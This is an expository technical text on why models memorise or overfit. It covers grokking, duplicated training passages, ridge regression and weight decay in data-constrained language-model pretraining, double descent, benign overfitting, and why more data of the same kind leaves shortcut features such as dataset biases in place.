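A model can memorise much less than its capacity allows. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number $p$, using half of all possible equations. For $p=139$, the answers to the 9,591 training equations carry about 68,000 bits. Each parameter held about 0.785 bits in this set-up, so a network with 87,000 parameters could store all the answers. Many larger networks nevertheless learned the general rule straight away, without memorising the answers first.

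Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how many passes through the data a network needs to learn the general rule, and how many it needs to memorise random answers with the same information content. The time to memorise depended almost entirely on the fraction $f$ of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx12\,e^{11.1f}.$$

A network takes about 37 passes through the data to memorise them if they would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half. Adding data therefore slows memorisation sharply in a network of the same size, long before the network is full. Across ten primes, the size at which networks began to memorise first closely tracked the size at which memorising became the faster route, but was typically about a third smaller.

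Larger primes give more equations, and the fitted curves predict that above $p\approx168$ no network of any size will consistently memorise first. None of the sizes Song and Ye tried did so at 193, 197 or 199, but there were five exceptions to this prediction at primes between 168 and 193. The formula is only a fit to small networks on one kind of arithmetic, so its constants will not carry over to language models. But a model with enough capacity to memorise may still generalise if generalising is quicker.

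### Independent examples and growing models

The derivation of $2^{-n}$ multiplies one half by itself $n$ times, which is valid only if the examples are independent. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 video frames from ten clips, and the frames in each clip share a label and a background. For background features, the dataset effectively has only 10 examples, so about 977 in a million irrelevant background features will fit it perfectly. Extra passes over the same data don't add independent examples either.

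The data must also grow relative to the model. As Basareh and colleagues note, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 that developers increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that leaves a model of any size 0.18 bits of capacity for each token. The 8-billion-parameter model had 1,875 tokens per parameter, and so about a hundredth as much capacity per token. The extra text per parameter reduced its room for memorisation, and a developer who enlarges the model in proportion to the data loses that benefit.

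### Duplicated passages

The figure of 2 bits per page is an average, and a model does not have to spread its capacity evenly. If a passage appears 256 times in the training set, storing it once lowers the loss on all 256 copies, so it can be worth the space even in a model far too small to store the rest of the text.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training text of language models. They chose at random how many times to insert each text, from zero to 256. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The insertions together made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that corpus, 16 copies of a biography were enough for it to fill in a missing detail almost every time, when the prompt supplied most of the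 rest of the biography.

One inserted copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on that question in three of the tests, but accuracy on other questions from the same tests improved little or not at all. On WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test, models did worse on memorised questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. As one would expect from an overfitting feature, the wording of the inserted question had become a cue for its answer, and the cue was useless or harmful elsewhere.

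When a text appeared the same number of times, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised it less than those trained on 100 billion. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so adding data reduces memorisation of a duplicated passage only if the new data doesn't contain a proportional number of copies. The larger models memorised text after fewer copies.

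Removing duplicates works fairly well against memorisation. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text, cites a 2022 result by Lee and colleagues that deleting exact copies cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. It also cites evidence that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies, so removing only identical text misses a lot. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined a corpus after a filter had removed near-identical documents. Sentences that occurred more than 20 times still made up 16.7% of the text. Some of that is ordinary reuse of short phrases, which a model should learn.

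### Rare cases

Even in text without duplicates, more data reduces memorisation of some texts more than others. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English web text than it could hold. Seventeen of the twenty texts it memorised most contained passages in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese text in full from its first token. The size of the English corpus hardly mattered for that text, because very little of the corpus helped to predict Japanese.

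The $n$ in $2^{-n}$ is the number of examples relevant to a given case. If a collection of a million photos contains one picture of a rare bird, half of all irrelevant yes/no features agree with its label, and the other 999,999 pictures may not help rule those features out.

Feldman showed that a learner often shouldn't ignore such examples. Suppose the data consist of many separate kinds of case, and knowing the label of one kind doesn't help predict the labels of the others. A kind that appears once in $n$ examples may be too rare to come up again, or it may have a frequency of about $1/n$ and come up regularly in an i.i.d. test set. The learner can't tell which from one example, so it does best to memorise the label either way. In Feldman's numerical illustration, there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common kind is proportional to $1/i$. About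 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

With ten times as many examples of the same 50,000 kinds, the share of one-off examples falls from 17% to about 2%. But if the number of kinds also grows tenfold, the share is still about 15%. Larger collections of text and images tend to include new subjects, so the second calculation is probably closer to what happens when developers scrape more of the web.

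Facts about individual people are an extreme case, since no general rule predicts them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on the errors of a language model that has learned to match its training text but has had no further training. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of items seen once to estimate the chance that the next item will be one not seen before. More text helps with a particular birthday only if it mentions that birthday again.

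## Why regularisation removes overfitting features

When a developer can't get more data, regularisation can limit how closely a model fits coincidences in the data it has. For linear regression with a ridge penalty, one can calculate the penalty's effect on each feature exactly.

### Shrinking a weight

Linear regression predicts the label as a weighted sum of the features. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that the features have an average of zero and are uncorrelated with each other in the training set, so that one can solve for each weight separately. Take a feature with variance $d$, and let $\hat w$ be the weight that fits the training set best without a penalty. Using some other weight $w$ raises the average squared error by $d(w-\hat w)^2$, so ridge regression minimises

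$$d(w-\hat w)^2+\lambda w^2 .$$

The derivative is zero when $d(w-\hat w)+\lambda w=0$, which gives

$$w=\frac{d}{d+\lambda}\,\hat w .$$

With λ = 0.1, a feature with variance 10 keeps 99% of its weight, one with variance 1 keeps 91%, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%, though no weight shrinks to zero.

Real features are usually correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. But we can always rewrite the data using uncorrelated combinations of the features, called principal directions, and apply the formula to each one. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives the formula in this general form.

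A direction has a high variance if many examples differ strongly along it, and a low variance if only a few do. In the stars and moons images, some pixels near the edge never fall inside a shape. If one of these pixels has a white speck in seven of the 4,000 images, its variance is about 0.00175, counting white as 1 and black as 0, and a penalty with λ = 0.01 removes 85% of its weight.

### An example with 200 observations

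Suppose there are 200 observations and 101 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. One feature is real and has a true weight of 1. The other 100 are irrelevant, so their true weights are 0. The label is the value of the real feature plus random noise with variance 1.

Without a penalty, each estimated weight misses its true value by a random amount with variance 1/200 = 0.005. On new examples, these misses add up to an *excess error*, the squared error beyond the noise that no model could predict, of

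$$101\times0.005=0.505 .$$

Almost all of it comes from the irrelevant features. Each has a weight of around 0.07, positive or negative, because it happened to correlate with the noise.

A penalty multiplies all the weights by $s=1/(1+\lambda)$, and the excess error becomes

$$(1-s)^2+0.505\,s^2 .$$

The first term is the error added by shrinking the real weight from 1 to $s$, and the second is the error that remains from the random misses. The total is lowest at $s=1/1.505\approx0.664$, which corresponds to λ = 0.505, and the excess error is then 0.505/1.505 ≈ 0.336. The irrelevant features' contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.22. The real feature's contribution rises from 0.005 to 0.115, because the model now gives it only about two-thirds of its true weight.

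A small enough penalty always reduces the error in this set-up. Shrinking the real weight adds about λ² to the error, while shrinking the misses removes about 1.01λ, which is much larger than λ² when λ is close to zero. Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some positive penalty always gives more accurate weights than no penalty, and *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction under the small additive effects* (2020) applies their theorem to predicting traits from genes.

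The penalty in this example shrinks the weights of the real and irrelevant features by the same third, because all the features have the same variance. It works much better if the irrelevant features are weak, for example if each has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1. The excess error without a penalty is still 0.505, because larger weights offset the lower variance. But with λ = 0.09, the irrelevant features keep 10% of their weight and the real one keeps 92%, and the excess error falls to 0.016. If instead the real feature is the weak one, with a variance of 0.01 and a true weight of 10, even the best penalty lowers the error by only about 0.0001.

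### Why the best penalty shrinks as data grow

For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the best penalty is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n\,\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, $n$ the number of observations and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ the sum of the squared true weights. In the example, this is 101/200 = 0.505. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) traces this choice of penalty to a 1975 paper by Hoerl and colleagues, and shows how to set it before collecting any labels, from the number of features and a guess at how predictable the label is.

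Since $n$ is in the denominator, 20,000 observations bring the best λ down to about 0.005. The excess error is then about 0.005 with or without the penalty, because the larger dataset has already made the chance correlations small. Keeping λ at 0.505 would raise the excess error to 0.115, more than 20 times what it is with no penalty.

Some papers add the penalty to the summed error instead of the average, which makes λ larger by a factor of $n$. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that the best λ on that scale is the same for every size of dataset. In the example it is 101. The summed error grows as observations are added, so a fixed λ has less and less effect.

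### Language models that reread their text

The computing power available to developers of language models is growing faster than the supply of text. Developers can respond by training on the same text several times, which gives the model more opportunity to fit the peculiarities of that text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. They first used the customary weight decay of 0.1. Too many passes through the text or too many parameters raised the loss on held-out text. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each.

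They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, or about 30 times the usual value. With these settings the loss fell steadily with size and closely followed

$$3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The formula predicts that ever larger models would approach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result under the standard recipe. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to get down to 3.43.

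The best weight decay roughly follows the ridge formula, in which the best λ is proportional to $p/n$. In these experiments it rose with the number of parameters, fell with the number of tokens, and stayed around 0.8 when the ratio between the two was constant. But going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same text raised the ratio about ninefold and the best weight decay only fourfold. Weight decay brought no benefit when Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

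Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar effect with 100 million tokens. Strong weight decay cut the loss of a model with 257 million parameters from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a second form of regularisation, also training on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss by a further 0.006 for their smallest model and about 0.03 for their largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters. To explain the gain, they analysed a simplified model of text in which each passage has one part unique to it and a shared part that also helps to predict other passages. Ordinary training can reach a low loss by relying almost entirely on the unique part. Hiding random tokens makes that part less reliable, so the model has to learn more from the shared part.

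### What strong weight decay costs

Strong weight decay also has a price, and Lovelace and colleagues measured both sides of the trade. Their formula for the loss is

$$E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\big(U(1+r)\big)^{\beta}}+c\cdot r\cdot\frac{N}{U}.$$

The last term is the overfitting damage from the first section, for a model with $N$ parameters that makes $r$ extra passes through $U$ distinct tokens. $E$ is a floor that the loss can't go below, the second term is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of having read too little text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to models that read their text once, while $c$ comes from the models that reread it. (The paper writes $P$ and $R$ for $c$ and $r$.) Fitting the formula separately for four strengths of weight decay gave these values:

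| Weight decay | Overfitting coefficient $c$ | Floor $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

A model with 250 million parameters that reads 100 million tokens eight times has $r=7$ and $N/U=2.5$. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduces its overfitting term by 0.28, from 0.40 to 0.12. If the model instead read 800 million different tokens once, there would be no overfitting term, and according to the formula the stronger weight decay would raise the loss by about 0.05. The penalty also shrinks useful weights, as it did with the real feature in the ridge example.

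The stronger setting therefore becomes useful with less computation when text is scarce. With 100 million distinct tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 becomes the best of the four once training uses about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. With 400 million, this takes about 13 times as much computation. The simple overfitting term is only an approximation, since the damage grows more than proportionally with the number of passes. A version with four fitted constants accounts for this and fits the results more closely, but it no longer expresses the effect of weight decay as a single number.

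A later study makes it doubtful that the thirtyfold increase is a general rule. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens and varied the batch size, the number of passages the model processes before each weight update. Strong weight decay mattered with batches of 512 passages and when distinct text was scarcer. With batches of 64, which gave the lowest loss, a weight decay of 0.3 remained best however many times the model went through the data. For the largest model, reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 and retuning the other settings lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977.

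Small batches make each update noisier, and Min suggests that this noise acts as regularisation. Cutting the text into different passages on each pass also helped, as did applying weight decay to the table of word vectors, which many recipes exempt. These two changes, along with using the same table for input and output, brought the loss down to 2.946.

Batch size can't fully explain the gap between weight decays of 0.3 and 3.2, because Kim and colleagues also used batches of 64. But they had a fifth as much distinct text as Min and presented it in the same order on every pass, whereas Min reshuffled it. Both differences would worsen overfitting and so raise the weight decay a model needs.

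### Double descent

Large models can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still predict well. This may seem to conflict with the findings above, since a penalty seems less necessary if fitting noise does so little harm. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of the subject, notes that even a linear model with more parameters than examples sometimes predicts better than every smaller one.

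Part of the answer comes from *double descent*. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can only just fit the training set, and then falls again. The same thing can happen as the dataset grows. The ridge example shows this once one drops the assumption that the features are exactly uncorrelated in the training set, which is never quite true of a random sample. If all the features are independent draws from a normal distribution, the average excess error is approximately:

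| Observations | Without a penalty | With the best penalty | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| 110 | 12.6 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.505 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

(With 50 observations, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the second column uses the one with the smallest sum of squares.)

Without a penalty, going from 50 observations to 110 makes the error eight times larger. When there are about as many observations as features, some combinations of features hardly vary in the sample, by chance. The model can use them to fit the noise, but only with very large weights, which cause large errors on new examples where those combinations vary normally. Because $d$ is close to zero for these combinations, $d/(d+\lambda)$ is too, so even a modest penalty removes most of the added error.

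The peak disappears with the best penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that for data of this kind, more observations never raise the expected error if λ is at its best value. They found similar behaviour in experiments with convolutional networks. The result doesn't hold for all data, and they give a counterexample in which the amount of noise differs between examples. Much of the evidence for double descent comes from models with little or no regularisation, so it gives little reason to avoid regularisation.

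### When fitted noise is harmless

The stronger form of the objection is *benign overfitting*, in which a model trained without a regularisation penalty fits all the noise in its training labels and still predicts almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens in linear regression.

Suppose the 100 irrelevant features in the example with 200 observations are replaced by 20,000 very weak ones, each with a variance of 0.0001. Infinitely many sets of weights now fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, even without a penalty. This model reproduces all 200 labels, including their noise, yet its excess error is only about 0.015.

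Each training example has its own pattern of values across the 20,000 weak features, and with so many features, any two patterns have very little in common. The model can therefore use an example's pattern to memorise the noise in that example's label. A new example has a different pattern, so the memorised noise barely affects the prediction. The real feature keeps nearly all of its weight, because using one strong feature takes much less total weight than using thousands of weak ones. The weak features have almost the same effect on the real feature's weight as a ridge penalty with λ = 0.01.

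According to Bartlett and colleagues, the error due to noise is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R_k}\right),\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}d_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}d_i^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of strong directions, and the sums run over the variances of the weak ones. $R_k$ is an effective count of the weak directions, equal to their actual number when they all have the same variance. In the example, the expression comes to 1/200 + 200/20,000 = 0.015. Fitted noise is harmless only if the weak directions greatly outnumber the examples.

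The total variance of the irrelevant features must also be small compared with the number of observations. In the example, it is 3, and there are 200 observations. If each of the 20,000 irrelevant features had a variance of 1, the model would use them to fit the real feature's contribution as well as the noise. Its excess error would be about 1, no better than if it ignored all the features. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that the outcome depends on the shape of the data's distribution and on how one measures the size of the weights.

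Ordinary neural networks don't seem to meet these conditions. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, flipped some of the training labels at random, and trained an image network until it fitted all of them. The more labels they flipped, the more test errors the network made, and larger training sets did not eliminate the extra errors. They call this *tempered* overfitting because the noise does lasting but limited harm. Networks whose training is stopped early do approach the lowest possible error as the data grow, and so does kernel regression with a ridge penalty, a method that predicts from the similarity between inputs. Regularisation is therefore still useful for large networks, at least when their labels contain noise.

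### What a feature costs in weight

A penalty on squared weights shrinks a feature more when the model needs a larger sum of squared weights to use it. Suppose each star or moon covers 1,000 white pixels. The model can classify the shapes by quarter, with an output of +1 for stars and −1 for moons, by giving each of the 40,000 pixels a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. The squares of these weights add up to 0.04. To produce +1 from a single speck, the model needs a weight of 1 on that pixel. That weight helps with only seven images, and its square is 25 times as large as the quarter rule's total. The penalty of λ = 0.01 that removed 85% of a speck's weight would shrink the quarter rule's weights by only 0.04%.

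Using the location of the shape adds little to the penalty because location affects many pixels in every image. This is true whether location is a shortcut or an intended feature. The penalty's effect on a shortcut depends on how much the intended feature would add to the penalty by comparison.

Tuning λ doesn't correct for this. Kim and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Min all chose their weight decay by its loss on held-out text from the same collection as the training text. The term "benign" also refers to error on new examples from the training distribution. If the intended feature isn't sufficient, a penalty that made the model stop using a shortcut would raise the validation loss, so a developer tuning λ in the usual way would reject the penalty as too strong.

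## Why more data of the same kind leaves shortcut features in place

A developer who can't count on weight decay to remove a shortcut might try a larger dataset instead. If the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, a short argument shows why this often fails:

1. A shortcut feature has an association with the label in the training distribution.
2. As the training set grows, the frequencies in it approach the probabilities of the training distribution.
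3. The shortcut's association in the training set therefore approaches its value in the distribution, which is not zero.

Step 1 is true by definition, whether the association exists in the world or comes from how people collected the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes these two origins. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass in photographs because they graze there. Another million photographs from the same source will mostly show cows on grass too. Step 2 is the law of large numbers. It applies only if the new examples come from the same process as the old ones, and they don't when a developer pools datasets from different sources.

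The argument shows only that the association will remain in the data. Whether a model relies on it depends on how much the intended feature reveals about the label.

### A biased collector

Gardner and colleagues analysed what happens when the people who collect the data introduce the association. For example, "amazing" might appear equally often in positive and negative reviews in a source of film reviews. A collector draws reviews from this source one at a time. If a negative review contains "amazing", the collector discards it with probability $r$ and draws another.

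Of every 100 reviews with the word that the collector draws, 50 are positive on average, and all of those stay in the dataset. The other 50 are negative, and $50(1-r)$ of them stay. Among the reviews with the word that end up in the dataset, the probability of a positive label is therefore

$$p=\frac{50}{50+50(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This formula does not depend on the size of the dataset. With $r=0.2$, the collector keeps 50 positive reviews for every 40 negative ones, so $p$ is 0.556 whether the dataset has a hundred such reviews or a billion.

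A larger dataset does make the estimate of $p$ more precise. If $n$ reviews in the dataset contain the word, the share of positive ones varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/n$. (The formula printed in the paper squares $p(1-p)$, which is a slip.) The typical deviation is about 0.05 for 100 reviews and 0.005 for 10,000. In Gardner and colleagues' significance test, the expected result is

$$z=\frac{0.556-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}\approx0.11\sqrt n .$$

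This gives a $z$ of 1.1 for 100 reviews and 11 for 10,000, and $z$ passes the threshold of about 5 at roughly 2,000 reviews. For an unbiased word, $z$ stays around 0, give or take 1, at every dataset size. More data therefore makes the collector's bias easier to distinguish from coincidence but does not weaken it.

Gardner and colleagues offer drawing and discarding examples as a rough model of the data that results from many kinds of bias. They don't claim that people collect data this way.

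### Sentence pairs written by people and by language models

The main example was SNLI, a 2015 dataset for natural language inference. Each example is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers produced the pairs by reading a photo caption and writing one sentence of each type. Captions tend to describe people doing things, so an easy way to contradict one is to write that somebody is sleeping.

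In 2021, Gardner and colleagues found that a very large number of words had a statistically significant association with one of the three labels, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there". Far fewer words had a significant association in a random 24% of the data, as one would expect if the associations were real but often weak.

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models learn these associations. They gave single-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for a label with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words. For a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. They think dataset size is the likely reason, but the two models also had different architectures, and single-word inputs are an unusual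 way to test a model.

More recent datasets of this kind can have stronger shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to language models from 2023 instead of crowd workers. They then trained classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair, which should not be enough to do the task. With three labels to choose from, these classifiers scored 72% on the human-written pairs and 86% to 96% on the machine-written ones. In the training sentences that GPT-4 wrote, the word "swimming" occurred 16,281 times, and 92% of the time the label was "contradiction". In the sentences from Llama 2, "Someone" occurred 4,092 times, almost always with the label "neutral", and the prompt's example of a neutral sentence contained that word. A developer could easily generate ten times as many sentences with the same model and prompt,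 but they would contain the same give-away words.

### Words that are real evidence

Gardner and colleagues treat every association between a single word and a label as spurious when the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together very different kinds of association. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both go with positive sentiment in a collection of reviews. A group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it.

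Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that words like "delicious" would be uninformative about sentiment only under very unusual conditions. If nine out of ten sentences contain no negation, whatever their sentiment, "delicious" appears mostly in positive sentences, and in negative ones only after something like "wasn't". With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, 90% of those containing "delicious" are positive. That share would fall to 50% only if people negated half of what they wrote. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that the label does depend on many of the words that researchers call spurious.

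Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that removing all such associations would be undesirable even if it were possible. In their smallest example, the training set has four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative phrases, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would make "very good" negative half the time, leaving the model nothing to learn. They also argue that when a sentence doesn't give the full context, a model needs default assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

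These objections seem right, but they don't affect the collector's formula. More reviews from the same source improve the estimates for "pizza" and "amazing", though we can't tell from either estimate which association will hold in another collection.

### What the best predictor does

With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model whose training successfully minimises the loss approaches the best predictor for the training distribution. Whether that predictor uses the shortcut depends on whether the intended feature is sufficient, meaning that the shortcut adds no information about the label once the intended feature is known.

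*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the two possibilities with handwritten digits whose colour matches their label in most training images. In one version of the dataset, random noise corrupts some labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label imperfectly and the colour provides extra information about it. In the other version, the labels are clean, so the shape determines the label and the colour adds nothing.

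### Noisy intended features

The effect of a noisy intended feature is easiest to calculate for a numerical label. Let the label $y$ have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The intended feature is $y$ plus noise with variance 1, and the shortcut is $y$ plus independent noise with variance 0.25. Everything follows a normal distribution, so the best predictor is a weighted sum of the two features. With weight $a$ on the intended feature and $b$ on the shortcut, the expected squared error is

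$$(1-a-b)^2+a^2+0.25\,b^2 .$$

The first term is the error from the part of $y$ that the prediction misses, and the other two come from the noise in the features. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$a=1-a-b\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25\,b=1-a-b .$$

So $b=4a$, and the solution is $a=1/6$ and $b=2/3$. The shortcut gets four times the weight because it has a quarter of the noise.

Ordinary least squares converges to exactly these weights as the number of examples grows. The shortcut's weight typically differs from 2/3 by about 0.05 with 100 examples and by about 0.005 with 10,000. It does not start to fall towards zero, however many examples are added.

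In deployment, suppose the shortcut varies as much as before but has lost its connection with the label, or has the opposite sign. The expected squared errors are:

| Predictor | i.i.d. test | Shortcut unrelated to the label | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the training distribution (weights 1/6 and 2/3) | 0.17 | 1.28 | 2.39 |
| Best using only the intended feature (weight 1/2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
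| Always predicting 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once the shortcut fails, the predictor that was best in training does worse than one that ignores its input. On an i.i.d. test, however, the shortcut predictor has a third of the error of the predictor that uses only the intended feature. That measurement is correct, because the shortcut does help on data of this kind, so a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

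*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) lists noise in the intended features as one known reason why deleting a shortcut lowers accuracy.

A cleverer training method couldn't find the intended feature from data like these either. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study methods that look for features whose relationship with the label is the same in every source of data. In their model, the label is a weighted sum of the intended features plus noise, and the shortcut features are copies of the label with different strengths and their own noise. They prove that if those strengths are the same in every source, such a method can't identify the intended features, however many examples it has. The numerical example shows why, since both of its features are noisy measurements of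 $y$ and only the names I gave them in the description mark one as intended.

### Sufficient intended features

If the intended feature fully determines the label, the best predictor doesn't need the shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this one of the most canonical cases in research on shortcuts. Ahuja and colleagues think most datasets with human labels fit this case, because people who label a photograph look at the animal and not at the grass. A blurred photograph is an exception, because the background may be the only clue the labeller has.

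Models rely on shortcuts in this situation too, which the distribution alone can't explain. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point this out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and look for the cause in the finite training set and in how gradient descent works. If the cause is a lack of data, more of the same data can help.

More data of the same kind can help by making the model better at extracting the intended feature. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of photographs of two kinds of animal, and a network reads the animal's shape correctly in 90%, with independent errors. For this network, the shape is in effect a noisy intended feature. Only the background is right in 9.5% of the photographs, and only the shape in 4.5%, so the network is more accurate if it follows the background when the two disagree. If more data raise its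 accuracy on shape to 99%, these figures become about 1% and 5%, and the network is more accurate if it follows the shape.

Results from Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained networks on coloured digits and tested them on digits where the relationship between colour and label had changed. With 500 training images, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 69%, while one that saw the digits in grey scored 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90% and 93%, narrowing the gap from 13 points to 3. However, the training images came from several sources in which colour predicted the label to different degrees. A single source might give a less encouraging result.

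In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show how much data this can take. Their inputs are lists of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label depends only on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as XOR. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a small fraction of examples. Each training step uses new examples, so the network can't succeed by memorising them.

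Without the shortcut, a small network learns XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that this amount of data is not enough when the shortcut is present and exceptions to it are sufficiently rare. As $d$ grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. In simulations with $d=100$ and more frequent exceptions, parts of the network learned XOR after about 500 steps of 5,000 examples each, or 2.5 million examples. The network eventually classified the exceptions correctly but never entirely stopped using the shortcut. Because every step used new examples, these experiments can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

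Nagarajan and colleagues give an example in which gradient descent is slow to discard a shortcut. The intended feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the shortcut takes the same two values and usually agrees with the label, so there are only four possible inputs. The linear classifier with the widest margin between the classes gives the shortcut no weight. Gradient descent moves towards that classifier, but extremely slowly. The shortcut's influence relative to the intended feature shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. A larger dataset would contain the same four inputs in nearly the same proportions, so it would hardly change this rate.

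More data also can't help if the shortcut has no exceptions, as with the location of the stars and moons. A linear example from Khani and Liang shows that extra data can increase reliance on a shortcut. The label is $2z_1+2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are intended features, and in one version the shortcut is $s=z_1+z_2$, which adds no information. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares. After a single example with $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, the shortcut gets a weight of 1. With enough examples to determine the label exactly, its weight rises to 4/3, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ get only 2/3 each. This model makes no errors on an i.i.d. test, but it fails when $s$ changes independently of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

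An i.i.d. test may not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, even though a model using a sufficient intended feature would score at least as well. If 5% of examples are exceptions to the shortcut, a model that follows only the shortcut scores 95%, which few developers would find suspicious. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports that classifiers tuned on ordinary validation accuracy all scored well on the validation data as a whole but consistently badly on the exceptions.

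A classifier can label every training example correctly, including those where the shortcut disagrees with the label, and still rely on the shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues describe a task where both features are 0 or 1 and the label equals the intended feature. A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on the intended feature, 0.9 on the shortcut and a threshold of 0.95 gets every possible training input right. If the shortcut takes the value 2 in deployment, for example because a background is greener than any in the training photographs, the classifier predicts 1 whatever the intended feature is.

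## When data from new sources removes a shortcut and when it adds one

Adding examples from one source does not change the associations in that source. A new source changes the training distribution, so its effect depends on what the new examples contain as well as how many there are.

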